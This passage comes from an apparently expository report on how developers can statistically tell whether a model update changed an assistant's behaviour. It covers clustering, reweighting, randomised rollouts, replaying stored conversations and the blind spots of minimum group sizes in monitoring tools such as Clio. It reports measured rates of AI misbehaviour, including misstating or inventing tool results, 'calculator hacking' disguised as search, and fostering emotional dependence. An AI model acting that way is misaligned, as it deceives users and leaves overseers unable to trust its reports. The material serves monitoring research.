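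### Several conversations from one user

The two-proportion test treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Someone who asks about the same medication five times may get five refusals for the same reason, which is weaker evidence of a general change than refusals to five different people.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ measures how similar a user's conversations are to each other, from 0 (no more similar than conversations from different users) to 1 (identical). If each user has five conversations and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 2,000 conversations then provide about as much information as 900 independent ones.

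The z must be divided by the square root of the design effect, which lowers it from 4.2 to about 2.8. That would still be convincing for a single cluster the analyst had chosen beforehand, but in a search of 5,000 clusters, about 25 would reach 2.8 by chance.

The analyst could instead keep one conversation per user, but this discards a lot of data. With 400 users in each period and the same rates, z would be about 1.9. It is better to draw users at random with replacement, include all their conversations, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty in the difference and accounts for some users having far more conversations than others. This requires the system to track which conversations belong to the same account, as Clio already does to count distinct accounts.

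### Ordinary variation between weeks

Even with these corrections, the test can only show that two weeks differ. Any two weeks differ somewhat because of holidays, news and school terms, and in very large samples these differences easily become statistically significant. If a cluster grew from 2,000 to 2,300 conversations in samples of ten million, z would be about 4.6, although a rise of 15% might be normal for that topic.

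The change after an update is therefore best compared with changes between weeks without one. Suppose the true refusal rate in the example cluster normally varies from week to week with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With sampling error included, the difference between two weeks then has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The observed rise of three points is only 1.9 times as large, so it would not stand out. A larger sample would barely help, because it doesn't reduce the real variation between weeks.

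The analyst can check the whole procedure by running it on pairs of earlier weeks with no update between them. If these pairs typically produce 40 "changed" clusters and the weeks before and after the update produce 45, there is little reason to think the update changed anything. Suitable pairs may be hard to find, though, because developers also change system prompts and serving software.

The choice of baseline also affects what a comparison can find. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* allows comparing each period with either the previous one or a fixed starting point. Comparing with the previous week can miss a slow change, such as refusals rising by 0.2 points a week for months. Comparing with a fixed starting point would reveal it, but users' requests will also have changed in that time.

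Some of the variation comes from the models themselves. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same items twice a day. Two runs of the same Claude model or of Gemini on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average, while most pairs of different models differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38, about as much as two runs of the same setting, so that difference could be noise. The model that labels conversations as refusals can be inconsistent in the same way. Running it twice on the same conversations shows how large a difference this inconsistency could produce.

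### Describing the difference in words

The tests described so far need something to count, such as refusals, but an update can change answers in ways that nobody has thought to count. Text also has no natural unit for measuring difference. In *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant described asking a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots varied, but every boy was called Joe and every dog Fido, and the participant wasn't sure whether to call the stories similar.

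Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to describe such differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts and a third lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software embeds and clusters these differences, and a model summarises each cluster in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". A judge model then checks on 500 other prompts how often each description applies and whether it names the right model.

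Comparing two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with this method showed that the newer version used more tables, a change Google had not documented. A simple count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also showed that another model, trained on risky financial advice, gave harmful advice. This description applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied.

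The method missed a subtler change. When the researchers tested it on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman, it detected only that the answers were shorter and worse. A rival method, which looks for differences in the features represented in another model's internal activity, also missed the assumption. Few of the prompts gave the model an opportunity to show this assumption, and it rarely did so even on those.

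*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) combines written descriptions with the statistics above. The method groups prompts by topic and has both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the models differ. Another model then scores new answers by how well they fit the hypothesis, without being told which model wrote them. The hypothesis passes if the scores separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

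To test the method, the researchers secretly instructed one copy of a model to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one hypothesis identified the persona, even though they had left out the prompts written about it. They then examined a model in which other software had edited ten facts, some of them about Albania. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other subjects. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change.

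The method also seems to produce few false alarms. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 hypotheses about personality and values passed. About 10 of 50 passed on prompts about people and other named subjects, where the model had become vaguer and less accurate. Comparing a model with an identical copy would be a cleaner test. Each hypothesis cost about nine cents on average, so checking 5,000 clusters would cost about $450. But Pope and colleagues warn that the method examines typical answers and may miss rare failures. A fault in one answer out of 10,000 would almost never appear among 20 pairs.

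Both methods have the two models answer the same prompts. Real conversations from two weeks contain different requests, so a judge might tell the weeks apart by what users asked. Comparing conversations within a cluster reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. An analyst can still use the descriptions as leads. For example, if one description is that answers now contain more tables, the analyst can add the facet "Does the answer contain a table?" and use the two-proportion test to compare the share of answers with tables in fresh samples from before and after the update.

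## How to tell a changed model from changed users

A difference between two weeks can be too large to be chance and still come from a change in the users. If refusals double after an update, the model may have become more cautious, or people may have started asking it for riskier things.

### What else changes around an update

A launch attracts new users, who tend to get different results from experienced ones. Anthropic (2026) found in its March Economic Index report that longer-term Claude users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. If a launch brings in many beginners, the average success rate can fall even if the new model is better. Users also move between products. The report also found that programming was moving from the Claude.ai website to the API, so an analyst who sampled only the website would have seen programming shrink.

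People also try out new features. Requests involving images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. The share jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released a new image generator, then partly fell back. A comparison made in the first weeks after the release would have overstated the lasting change.

What users talk about changes with the season and the day of the week, even when nothing launches. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2025. Science and language learning became less common in summer, and conversations about relationships surged around Valentine's Day. People talked about programming more than games on weekdays, and games more than programming at weekends. An analyst can allow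 for weekends by comparing whole weeks, but that would not separate the effects of a June update from those of the school holidays starting at the same time.

Comparing only accounts that were active both before and after the update excludes new users, but existing users also change what they ask. The share of ChatGPT messages related to work fell from 47% to 27% between June 2024 and June 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of this to people changing what they asked rather than to new people joining. Keeping only long-standing accounts would have left most of that change in the data. It would also have excluded anyone who stopped using the assistant because they disliked an update.

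Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on OpenAI's replay method. The typical rate changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Launches made the bigger difference only for the rates that changed most. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts between launches, so changes in users may not explain all of the weekly variation.

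### Correcting for the mix of topics

The simplest correction is to calculate what the overall rate would have been if the mix of topics had stayed the same. The table applies this to the earlier example of programming and medical requests, with 10,000 conversations each week.

| Topic | Conversations before | Refused before | Conversations after | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 7,000 | 140 (2%) |
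| Medical | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 3,000 | 300 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | 10,000 | 440 (4.4%) |

The model refuses the same share of requests on each topic in both weeks, but the overall refusal rate rises by more than half. To correct for the changed mix of topics, the analyst multiplies each topic's new refusal rate by its old share of traffic and adds the results: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. This equals the old overall rate, so the change in topics explains the entire rise.

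Suppose the model has also become more cautious and refuses 12% of medical requests. The overall rate after the update is 5.0%, and the corrected rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3.0%. The overall rate rose by 2.2 percentage points, but with the old mix of topics it would have risen by only 0.2.

The estimated change depends on the choice of weights. With the new mix in both weeks, the rate would have risen 0.6 points, from 4.4% to 5.0%. The old weights show what the update would have done to last month's traffic, while the new weights show how many extra refusals today's users are getting. An analyst who follows a model over several updates needs to use the same weights throughout so that the corrected rates are comparable.

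The overall rate can rise even when the rate for each kind of request falls, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If refusals fell to 1.5% of programming requests and 8% of medical ones, the overall rate would still rise from 2.8% to about 3.5%, because medical requests have become much more common. The corrected rate would fall to about 2.2%.

Reweighting takes little effort and uses data the developer already has, but it works poorly for topics that have appeared or nearly disappeared. A topic that did not exist before the update has an old weight of zero, so a fault confined to a new image editor would not affect the corrected rate. A topic that has almost vanished keeps its old weight but has few conversations left to measure. If it once made up 10% of traffic and now has 50 conversations, a refusal rate of 10% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which adds 0.4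 points of noise to the corrected overall rate.

The analyst also needs to correct for differences other than topic. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the gap in success between experienced and new Claude users remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, model, country and use case, so topic weights would not fully correct for an influx of beginners. The analyst could also divide the data by account age and language, but 5,000 clusters, four age bands and ten languages make 200,000 groups, most of them nearly empty. A statistical model can combine many such attributes into one weight per conversation, but only if somebody recorded them.

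### Where reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that the requests within a topic stay the same. If the requests in a medical cluster become riskier, the extra refusals will still look like a change in the model after reweighting. Narrower clusters help, but users can also change how they phrase the same request. Someone who has learned that the new model handles long instructions well may write a page of them instead of a line.

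Clusters that depend on the model's replies cause another problem. Tamkin and colleagues extract facets from the whole conversation, so a summary may mention that the assistant refused. In a hypothetical sample of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 are in a medical cluster with a 10% refusal rate, 100 are in a cluster of refused requests, and the model refuses 2% of the rest. After an update, the model refuses 100 more medical requests, and those conversations move into the cluster of refused requests because their summaries mention the refusal.

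The true overall refusal rate has risen by one percentage point, from 3.8% to 4.8%. But the medical cluster now holds 900 conversations with 100 refusals, so its rate has barely changed, while the cluster of refusals has doubled in size. Reweighting removes that growth as if it came from a change in what users want, so the corrected rate is 3.9%, which hides nearly all of the increase.

Forming the clusters from the user's first message alone is a sensible precaution, because the model has not yet replied. The model can still affect each cluster's share of conversations. If its answers get worse, people may start new conversations to try again, and the topics where it fails most will appear to grow.

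### Running both models at once

A developer can avoid most of these problems by running the old and new models at the same time and assigning users to them at random. Both groups then go through the same exam season and, with enough users, contain about the same proportions of students, programmers and beginners. A difference too large to be due to chance then comes from the model or from how people respond to it.

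Randomly assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single conversations, since someone who switches between models will carry habits from one to the other. Letting users choose their model doesn't replace random assignment, because people who pick the new model are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than those who don't. Comparing rates within a cluster can also mislead. If the new model is better at programming, people may give it harder programming tasks, which may raise its error rate in that cluster.

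Random assignment has to start before everyone gets the new model, so it cannot help with unplanned faults. It can also take a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a fault has doubled from one conversation in 10,000 to two, a developer would need about 235,000 conversations from each model, even if every conversation came from a different person. Like any comparison, random assignment only shows differences in what somebody measures. OpenAI ran an A/B test on the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 and still released it.

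A randomised experiment measures the total effect of a new model, including the effect of users adapting to it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) showed how large the effect of adaptation can be in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator, with at least ten attempts in 25 minutes. They randomly gave each person either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which. People with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches, but they also wrote descriptions that were 24% longer on average, and this gap widened during the session as they adapted to the model.

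### Replaying stored requests

Jahani and colleagues ran the descriptions that people had written for DALL-E 2 through both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 to find out how much of the improvement came from the model itself. The new model accounted for about half. The other half came from the way DALL-E 3's users wrote. Their longer descriptions brought no clear benefit when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, so the full gain required both the new model and the new way of writing.

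This is the clearest way to isolate a behaviour shift as defined here, because the requests are identical. But a developer who had replayed only the DALL-E 2 descriptions would have seen half of the improvement, and might have missed a fault that appeared only with longer descriptions.

Two details of the experiment are worth copying. The researchers generated ten images for each description, because the same description gives a different image every time. They also generated new images from both models at the same time, instead of reusing those from the experiment several weeks earlier, in case either model had changed since.

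OpenAI's replays apply the same idea to text. Williams and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-5 to check whether each answer showed any of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Nine of these concerned misalignment, such as lying about tool use, and were slightly refined versions of categories in a December 2025 OpenAI blog post on production evaluations. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its predictions before looking at the real rates, though it had improved the procedure after the model's release.

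In real use, the rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65 per 100,000 answers with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. In the replay, where GPT-5.4 answered requests from GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate was 198. Almost the whole increase appeared even though the requests were the same, which strongly suggests that it came from the model rather than its users.

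Answers that encouraged users to depend emotionally on the assistant rose from 13 to 32 per 100,000 in real use, but the rate in the replay was only 11. Users may have brought different conversations to the new model, or the replay may not have reproduced the conditions of real use.

Replaying the new model's own conversations separates these explanations. If GPT-5.4 answers the same messages again and misbehaves at a different rate than it did in ChatGPT, the replay caused the difference. If it misbehaves at different rates on old and new conversations replayed in the same way, the difference comes from the conversations.

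Williams and colleagues found that the replay setup caused most of the largest errors. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Without errors from the setup, the largest error across the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5, so a change in conversations can still have a substantial effect on the measured rate.

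The team suspects this happened mainly because it used different software from the software that served real users, a problem it has since fixed. A replay with the same weakness would miss faults in serving software like those of August 2025, because it cannot reproduce a fault in software it bypasses.

For an analyst who wants to explain a change, replaying the same requests through both models is therefore safer than comparing a replay of the new model with old production figures, because many errors in the setup will then affect both sets of results equally. This doesn't help if the setup suppresses a behaviour almost completely, as it apparently did with calculator hacking.

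### How well OpenAI's replays worked

The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 at an update. OpenAI's usual test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted it correctly in 7. This is a large difference, though it is based on only 13 cases.

Predicting exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2, partly because many rates hardly changed. The replays were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They are therefore more useful for investigating a suspected large change than for measuring a small one.

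Replays can also be used to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the replayed answers would have found it before release, but that is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. When the team searched 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, it found nothing new and concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about one answer in 35,000. That conclusion holds only if the search would detect anything that appeared ten times, which the team did not test for rare faults.

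A replay cannot show how the user would have answered a different reply. If the new model asks for clarification where the old one gave an answer, the user might explain, complain or leave, but the stored conversation doesn't include that reaction. The earlier replies in the conversation also come from the old model. Suppose someone becomes convinced over 20 messages that their neighbours are spying on them, and the old model agrees each time. Replaying the last message would test how the new model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, but the new model might have kept it from going wrong at the second message.

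A developer can have another model play the user and continue the conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But their judge labelled only the final answer in each conversation, so the result is weak evidence about whether simulation helps detect faults that build up slowly.

Stored requests also become outdated. OpenAI warns that a new tool, a world event or a change of season can alter what people ask, and recommends replaying the most recent conversations available. The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A fault in how the new model reads attached files would have gone unnoticed.

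Replays are harder still when the assistant acts on files or websites. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions and mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6%. The method therefore looks promising for programming, though the test used sessions by OpenAI's own staff working with the company's own code.

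### When the judge changes

These designs usually rely on a language model to judge whether an answer was a refusal or a lie. If the developer updates this judge between the two periods, the update can look like a change in the assistant. The judges in OpenAI's own tests had changed since GPT-5's release, so Williams and colleagues used recomputed GPT-5 scores when comparing it with later models.

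The remedy for a new judge, as for a new summarising model, is to run it on the old conversations too. Suppose the old judge found refusals in 4% of conversations before the update, and the new judge finds them in 7% of conversations after it. If the new judge also finds refusals in 6% of the old conversations, the change of judge accounts for two of the three percentage points of increase, and the remaining point comes from the conversations.

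Running the old judge on the new conversations provides a further check. A result of 5% would confirm the one-point rise. If it found only 4%, the two judges' results would conflict on whether anything had changed. This could happen if the new model declines some requests by politely changing the subject, and only the new judge classifies that as a refusal. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a refusal before concluding whether the rate had risen.

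Rerunning a judge requires the old conversations, which the developer may have deleted. If so, the developer can run both judges on the same current conversations before retiring the old judge. This shows how the judges differ on the current model's answers, though they may differ in other ways on the next model's. It is simpler to label the whole period with one model. Chatterji and colleagues did this for work and non-work messages, so a change of judge cannot explain the fall in work-related use.

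Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate when the assistant changes. Williams and colleagues count a fact as fabricated if the model presents it as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise, so the judge has to read that reasoning. If a new model wrote down less of its reasoning, the judge would find fewer fabrications even if the model made up just as many. To check for this, a developer can collect answers from each model that people have identified as having the fault, and measure what share of each model's answers the judge catches.

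## What minimum group sizes hide

The comparisons described so far require the number of conversations in each cluster. Clio shows this number only for clusters that reach its minimum group sizes, so a rare fault may not appear in the results.

Anthropic does not publish Clio's minimums. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, each insight must represent "a meaningful diversity of users and inputs". The calculations below use an illustrative minimum of 50 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of Clio's privacy protections, also uses 50 as an example.

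### A fault that becomes more common

Suppose a fault occurs in one conversation in 50,000 before an update and one in 20,000 after it. A sample of a million conversations from each period should contain about 20 cases before the update and 50 after it. For simplicity, assume that all the cases end up in one cluster with nothing else in it, and that each case comes from a different account.

The actual counts vary by chance, and for rare events in a large sample they follow the Poisson distribution. With 20 cases expected, the chance of the sample containing at least 50 is about one in 80 million. With 50 expected, the chance is about 52%. The cluster is therefore almost certain to be missing before the update, and nearly as likely to be missing as visible after it.

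An analyst who could see the raw counts would do better. For two samples of the same size, z is approximately the difference between the counts divided by the square root of their sum:

z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

If the analyst had decided beforehand to look for this fault, a z of 3.6 would be strong evidence that it had become more common. Samples of this size would detect the increase about 95% of the time at the 5% significance level. But in a search of 5,000 clusters, the Bonferroni correction requires a z of about 4.4, which the increase would reach only about one time in five, even with no minimum group size. Part of the loss therefore comes from not knowing where to look, and removing the minimum would not recover it.

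With samples of 1.5 million conversations, the expected counts would be 30 before the update and 75 after it, and the typical z would rise to 4.4. A minimum of 50 would almost never hide the cluster after the update, but it would still hide the earlier count, which the analyst needs for the comparison.

### How large the sample has to be

At the old rate of one in 50,000, a sample of about 150,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. A 95% chance of at least 50 cases requires an expected count of about 62, which takes 3.1 million conversations. A minimum group size of 50 therefore increases the required sample about twentyfold.

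The table shows the rarest fault that would have a 95% chance of reaching each minimum group size, under the same favourable assumptions. The sample sizes come from Anthropic's 2026 studies with outside researchers, its 2024 overview of Claude use and its 2024 comparison of languages.

| Minimum | 250,000 conversations | 1 million | 2.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no minimum) | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 762,000 |
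| 10 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 145,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 19,500 |

A sample of 250,000 would be far too small to show the fault in the example. It would contain about five cases before the update and 12 or 13 after it, so a minimum group size of 50 would hide both. Even the sample of 2.28 million would show the fault at its old rate only about 28% of the time.

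Money is probably not the main obstacle to larger samples. At the 2024 prices Tamkin and colleagues estimated, a run on 3.1 million conversations would cost about $1,500. But a new feature or a small product may not have that many conversations in a week, and waiting several weeks delays finding the fault. The extra cases may also be split among narrower clusters, because the number of clusters grows with the sample.

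### Missing clusters are not empty

A cluster missing from the results could contain anywhere from 0 to 49 conversations, and an analyst who treats it as empty will get false alarms. Suppose a cluster grows from 49 conversations to 51, a difference well within chance. The analyst sees a new cluster and compares 0 with 51, which gives a z of 7.1. That would be significant even after the correction for 5,000 clusters, but the correct z is 0.2. If the cluster shrinks back to 49, it disappears from the results, and the analyst may conclude that somebody has fixed the problem.

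Clusters close to the minimum will often appear and disappear like this. A cluster that averages 50 conversations per period will be visible in exactly one of two periods about half the time. When it is visible, it will contain about 55 conversations on average, so an analyst who never sees the low counts will also overestimate its usual size.

A cautious analyst can assume that a missing cluster was just below the minimum, with 49 conversations. A newly visible cluster then needs at least 71 conversations to count as significantly larger, or 104 when searching 5,000 clusters. In the example, the count after the update averages 50 and would reach 71 only about three times in a thousand. The cluster becomes visible about half the time, but the analyst could almost never show from these two samples that the fault had become more common.

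A longer record is more informative. If the fault had always averaged 50 cases per sample, the chance of it staying below the minimum in all ten earlier samples would be about one in 1,500. A cluster that was absent from ten samples and then appears is therefore probably new or growing, if the cluster boundaries have not changed.

Hiding small clusters can also distort the shares of the visible ones. Suppose clusters below the minimum size contain 5% of conversations before an update and 8% after it. If the analyst divides the size of each visible cluster by the total for all visible clusters, a topic that stayed at 10% of traffic will appear to grow from 10.5% to 10.9%. It is better to divide by the full sample size and list the hidden conversations as a separate category. A jump in that category would show that something had changed among the rare topics, but not what.

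### Minimums inside a cluster

Clustering both periods together partly solves the problem of missing clusters. The combined cluster in the example would contain about 70 cases and would almost always pass a minimum of 50. But the analyst still has to divide it by period, which produces smaller groups. In its 2026 appendix, Anthropic explains that it also suppresses any overlap between two categories that contains too few users. If the system treats each period as a category, the 20 cases from before the update will still be missing.

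An analyst may still be able to calculate a hidden count by subtraction. If a cluster has 70 cases and 50 come from after the update, the other 20 must come from before it. This fails if two or more categories are missing, because the analyst then knows only their sum. Anthropic acknowledges that such subtraction is possible. In its example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

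The minimum group size can also hide a change in how often a behaviour occurs within a topic. A million conversations split into 5,000 clusters average 200 per cluster. If the refusal rate in a cluster of that size rises from 4% to 10%, refusals increase from 8 to 20, and a minimum of 50 hides both figures. At a refusal rate of 4%, a cluster needs about 1,250 conversations for its refusals to reach that minimum. The analyst can merge neighbouring clusters to reach it, but this makes a change confined to one of them harder to see.

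Dividing the data by language as well makes the groups even smaller. In the earlier example, an update raises refusals from 5% to 25% for the 1% of users who write in a particular language. If those users account for 1% of conversations, refusals in that language would rise from 125 to 625 in a sample of 250,000, an obvious increase. But a topic cluster of 2,000 conversations would contain only about 20 in that language. The analyst would know that users of the language were getting more refusals but not which requests the model was refusing.

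### Minimums on accounts

Analysing more conversations can bring a group above a minimum number of conversations, but not always above a minimum number of accounts. Suppose a fault affects 30 people who use an unusual piece of software with the assistant, and each of them has 100 conversations in a week. Even if the developer analysed every conversation, the 3,000 faulty ones would come from only 30 accounts, so a minimum of 50 accounts would hide them all.

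If 400 people are affected, the sample size again determines whether the group meets the minimum. If each person has ten conversations in a week, a 1% sample of the traffic will include about 40 of their conversations, from about 38 accounts, and 38 accounts is below the minimum. A 2% sample would include about 73 accounts.

This loss is partly intentional. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees, so Clio should not show a fault that affects only one such business. This can be bad for the users the rule protects, because their problem goes unnoticed. They might prefer that the developer find the fault, but the developer can't ask them without identifying them.

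Requiring each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts does help detect changes, because it removes clusters created by one very active person, which could otherwise look like a new trend.

### Published minimums

Google required at least ten users per cluster in its ATLAS study of Gemini, and OpenAI required at least 100 in its research on ChatGPT. The size of the sample matters as much as the minimum. ATLAS covered 14.65 million interactions, so under the assumptions of the table, a pattern that occurred in one interaction in 930,000 would have had a 95% chance of reaching ten users. To have the same chance of reaching 100 users in a sample of that size, a pattern would have to occur in about one interaction in 125,000.

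Before Anthropic shared the results of its 2026 studies, privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried to identify users from them. They could not, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic called a higher minimum number of users the most effective remedy and plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies.

If the present minimum were 50 and Anthropic doubled it, the fault in the example would almost certainly not appear, even after the update. The plan applies to studies like those of 2026, whose results Anthropic shares with outsiders. A developer could use a lower minimum for its own checks after an update, since fewer people see those results.

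### Rare cases inside large clusters

In the example so far, all the cases of a fault end up in one cluster. If k-means instead divides them evenly between two clusters, each will receive about 25 cases after the update and have no realistic chance of reaching 50. A fault that occurs across many subjects may have one or two cases in each of dozens of topic clusters.

Scattered cases are already in the results, inside clusters that are large enough to pass the minimum but are about something else, so removing the minimum would not make them easier to find. If all the cases join a cluster of 200 other conversations on a related subject, and the number of cases rises from 20 to 50, the cluster grows from 220 to 250. The 30 additional conversations gave a z of 3.6 on their own, but in this cluster they give a z of about 1.4, which chance could easily produce. The cluster's name would probably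 not mention the fault either.

K-means tends to put rare cases in large clusters because of what it tries to minimise, which is the total squared distance between the points and their cluster centres. It has only k centres to place. Giving n unusual conversations a centre of their own, instead of leaving them in a cluster with N others, reduces the total by

D² × nN / (n + N)

where D is the distance between the average position of the unusual conversations and that of the others. Using the centre to split an ordinary cluster of N conversations in two reduces the total by about 0.64 × N × s², where s is the standard deviation of the cluster along its widest direction. (The 0.64 assumes that the points follow a bell curve in that direction.)

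With 50 unusual conversations and ordinary clusters of 2,000, a separate centre is worthwhile only if D is more than about five times s. With ordinary clusters of 200, D needs to be only about 1.8 times s. A larger k therefore makes it easier for rare cases to get their own cluster, but it divides ordinary topics into smaller clusters, more of which fall below the minimum.

Outsiders can't do this calculation for Clio, because Anthropic keeps k secret to avoid helping people who plan coordinated misuse. Faults in the model must have a similar threshold, a volume below which they won't form a distinct cluster, and outsiders can't tell what it is.

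Merging small clusters, as Anthropic Insights does, keeps their conversations from disappearing, but it can also dilute a rise in one of the merged activities and make it hard to recognise.

Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio's poor grouping of rare topics an operational limitation, which better models or a better design might reduce. They consider its inability to find rare behaviours fundamental, because Clio only identifies patterns across many conversations. They also warn that Clio cannot prove that a pattern is absent. For example, if a search after an update finds no cluster of dangerous medical advice, the model may still be giving such advice, either in too few conversations to meet the minimum cluster size or in conversations grouped into a large cluster about health.

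### Evidence from disease surveillance

Anthropic's published tests of Clio did not measure how often it finds a small group of cases in a large sample. Epidemiologists have run similar tests for disease outbreaks. Health agencies look for places with unusually many patients, but exact home addresses can identify people, so many systems record only the zip code. Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2006), in *Privacy protection versus cluster detection in spatial epidemiology*, measured how this affects detection by adding simulated outbreaks to real records of emergency visits. They detected more of the outbreaks with exact addresses than with zip codes or census tracts, and the difference was especially clear when an outbreak crossed a boundary between these areas.

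In a one-page summary published in 2007, Olson and colleagues reported one version of the test, in which they took three years of visits to a children's hospital for respiratory illness and added ten cases within a radius of 0.5 to 3 km. Software then searched the map for areas with more cases than chance would explain. It found a significant cluster in 73% of the tests with exact addresses, but in only 45% when the researchers moved every patient to the centre of their zip code. The clusters it found with zip codes also contained an average of ten unrelated patients, compared with four with exact addresses.

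*Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection* (Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues, 2007) compared 12 levels of grouping on 3,000 invented maps, each with 90 scattered cases and an outbreak of ten. The software found nearly all the outbreaks with exact locations but only about 40% with the coarsest grouping. Grouping also caused more false alarms. The software reported an outbreak in the wrong place on about 2% of maps with exact locations and on nearly 20% or more with any grouping, and this share rose only slowly as the groups got coarser. If conversation clusters behave the same way, making them somewhat smaller would help analysts find more real changes but wouldn't remove most of the false ones.

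Not every study has found a large loss in detection. *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* (Jones and Kulldorff, 2012) added 10,000 artificial outbreaks to records of viral lung infections in Tennessee. The chance of detecting an outbreak fell by an average of only about 1.4% when cases were grouped by zip code and 2.0% when grouped by county. But the outbreaks were much harder to locate. The share of cases in the reported clusters that belonged to the outbreak fell by about 26% with zip codes and 37% with counties.

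Jones and Kulldorff attribute the disagreement with Ozonoff and colleagues to differences in design. Their outbreaks varied in size and intensity, whereas Ozonoff and colleagues always used ten cases and a very high local risk. The outbreaks in Tennessee could also be up to 48 km in radius, so many covered several zip codes. For outbreaks of up to 16 km, the chance of detection never exceeded 26% even with exact addresses, so less precise locations could not lower it much. These outbreaks also occurred within three months, and the software could still use the dates after the researchers had blurred the locations. The date of an update could similarly help someone analysing conversations, if the developer keeps precise dates.

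How many outbreaks are missed also depends on how the data are protected. In *A context-sensitive approach to anonymizing spatial surveillance data*, Cassa, Grannis and colleagues (2006) moved each patient's location at random by an average of 0.25 km instead of grouping patients by area. The share of outbreaks detected fell by less than 4%, probably because the cases in an outbreak stayed fairly close together.

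The comparison with conversations holds best for dilution. An outbreak that straddles two zip codes may not stand out in either, just as a fault may not stand out when k-means splits its cases between two clusters. But grouping patients by zip code keeps every patient in the data, even when an area has only three. A minimum group size would delete those three, so these studies don't measure the effect of suppression, and the total loss in a system like Clio could be larger.

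But k-means draws its boundaries from the conversations themselves, whereas zip codes have nothing to do with disease. If the summaries mention a new fault and there are enough cases, k-means may put those cases in their own cluster, which would make the fault easier to find than an outbreak divided by a zip code boundary. Either way, the percentages are unlikely to carry over, because the outbreaks of Ozonoff and colleagues made up a tenth of all the cases on the map, while the fault in the example affects 50 conversations in a million.

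## What redaction and short summaries hide

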